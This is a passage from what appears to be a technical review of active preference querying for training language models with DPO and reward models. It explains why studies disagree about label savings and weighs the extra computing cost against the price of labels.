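DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a good response with a much worse one. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random pairs. However, DeltaQwen did at least as well without any labels, so it is possible to save many DPO labels without estimating uncertainty. DeltaQwen did much worse than random querying at reward modelling.

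The advantage over random querying also depended on the training algorithm. DRTS led by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with a related method called IPO, and 1.5 with another called SimPO. The SimPO lead is no larger than the variation between SimPO runs.

The reward model results are less certain than the table suggests. In a check with five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 27.7 and 28.2 points on average, about the same as random querying in the main comparison, although the settings may have differed. In the same check, their gains after DPO were still far above random, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

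### Why the results disagree

The results differ partly because the scores measured different things. Asghari et al. and Singhal et al. used disagreement between reward heads, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and both found a benefit over random choice. Oh et al. used the policy's probabilities and found no benefit. But InfoMax also used disagreement and did worse than random choice after DPO, so measuring epistemic uncertainty isn't enough to guarantee a benefit.

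Even a good estimate of uncertainty can lead to the wrong comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) proved that, in a simple problem without prompts, a method that favours uncertain options can keep comparing two poor options with each other for an exponentially long time, when it needs to compare them with the good one.

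How the answer is used seems at least as important. In Asghari and colleagues' system, a reward model learns from the chosen pair and then trains the policy largely on other pairs, which it picks for their large gaps. The query can therefore be informative without being a good example for the policy to imitate, whereas in plain DPO the same pair must be both. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model and could not make it competitive. AERO is a partial exception. It trains its policy with DPO, but its filter removes likely near-ties and its synthetic labels add pairs with a clear winner.

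Oh and colleagues' rule selects comparisons with large reward gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but it failed, probably because it uses the DPO reward gap. That gap measures how far the policy has already moved, so the rule favours preferences that the policy has already learned. DeltaUCB instead uses a separate reward model to find gaps that the language model hasn't learned yet.

Much of the difference in reported savings comes from the choice of baseline. A tenfold saving over offline training is compatible with no measured gain over online random querying, because online training alone may account for much of the tenfold saving. Savings measured against random querying from the same pool are smaller, such as BAL-PM's 33%.

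Oh and colleagues offer two explanations of their own. One is that responses from the current policy are already so informative that a random pair is good enough. Melikidze and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they repeated DRTS with smaller sets of models. With all 30 models, the gain after DPO was 11.2 points. It fell to 1.7 with only the 15 largest, whose responses were probably all good, but was still 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest. A selection rule therefore needs responses that differ in quality, and several responses from one policy may not differ enough. This can't be the whole explanation, since Asghari and colleagues also drew all their responses from one policy. Melikidze and colleagues also didn't test random querying on the smaller sets, where it may have done worse too.

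The other explanation is that strong pretraining leaves little for active querying to add. If so, the benefit should shrink as models grow, but there is no sign of this so far. Asghari and colleagues trained the largest policy of the four studies and reported the largest saving, and BAL-PM's saving hardly changed with the size of its base model. None of the four studies trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, so the question is still open for larger models.

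The reward model's starting point may matter more than the policy's size. Singhal and colleagues built their ensemble on PairRM, a model already trained to compare responses, and Melikidze and colleagues built theirs on a strong existing reward model, so the label counts leave out the preference data used to train those earlier models. A project in a specialised field, where no such reward model exists, might save fewer labels.

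All four studies used programs as labellers. A program applies the same scoring function to every pair, which is easier to learn than the opinions of a group of people. Singhal and colleagues' labeller made no random errors. Melikidze and colleagues' judge matched human choices 62.7% of the time on one benchmark, so savings measured with its labels might not carry over to people. The experiments with human comparisons of summaries are inconclusive, because BAL-PM saved labels but Gleave and Irving found no benefit.

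### Computing cost against label cost

Active querying takes extra computation, mainly because the model has to generate many responses that nobody will label. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating with their active rule, about 20 times the 9 seconds with random querying. Over three runs on the smallest model, AERO used about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours as online DPO (about 160 versus 67) but less than half as many labels (81,800 versus 192,000).

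In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, choosing the pairs took 32 GPU-hours, but generating the 30 responses per prompt took 600. Random querying would have needed only two responses per prompt, or about 40 GPU-hours if all the models took the same GPU time per response.

To compare these costs with the price of labels, suppose a GPU-hour costs $3. At that price, AERO spent an extra $280 on computing and used 110,000 fewer labels, or about a quarter of a cent per label avoided. Melikidze and colleagues' extra computing cost about 3 cents per question. Oh and colleagues' rule cost 14 cents per cycle, which is less per label if a cycle covers a whole batch.

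Let p be the price of a label and c the extra computing cost of each chosen query. If random querying needs k times as many labels for the same result, choosing is cheaper when

c < (k − 1) × p

BAL-PM's saving of a third means k = 1.5, so choosing a query is worthwhile only if the extra computing costs less than half the price of a label. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, the limit is 65 cents, and all three methods cost well below that. For synthetic labels at one to two cents each, the limit is between half a cent and one cent, so a project that spends 3 cents choosing each query would do better to buy more random labels. If k is 1 or less, as it seems to have been for Oh and colleagues' rule in most settings, choosing queries saves no money even if the computing is free.
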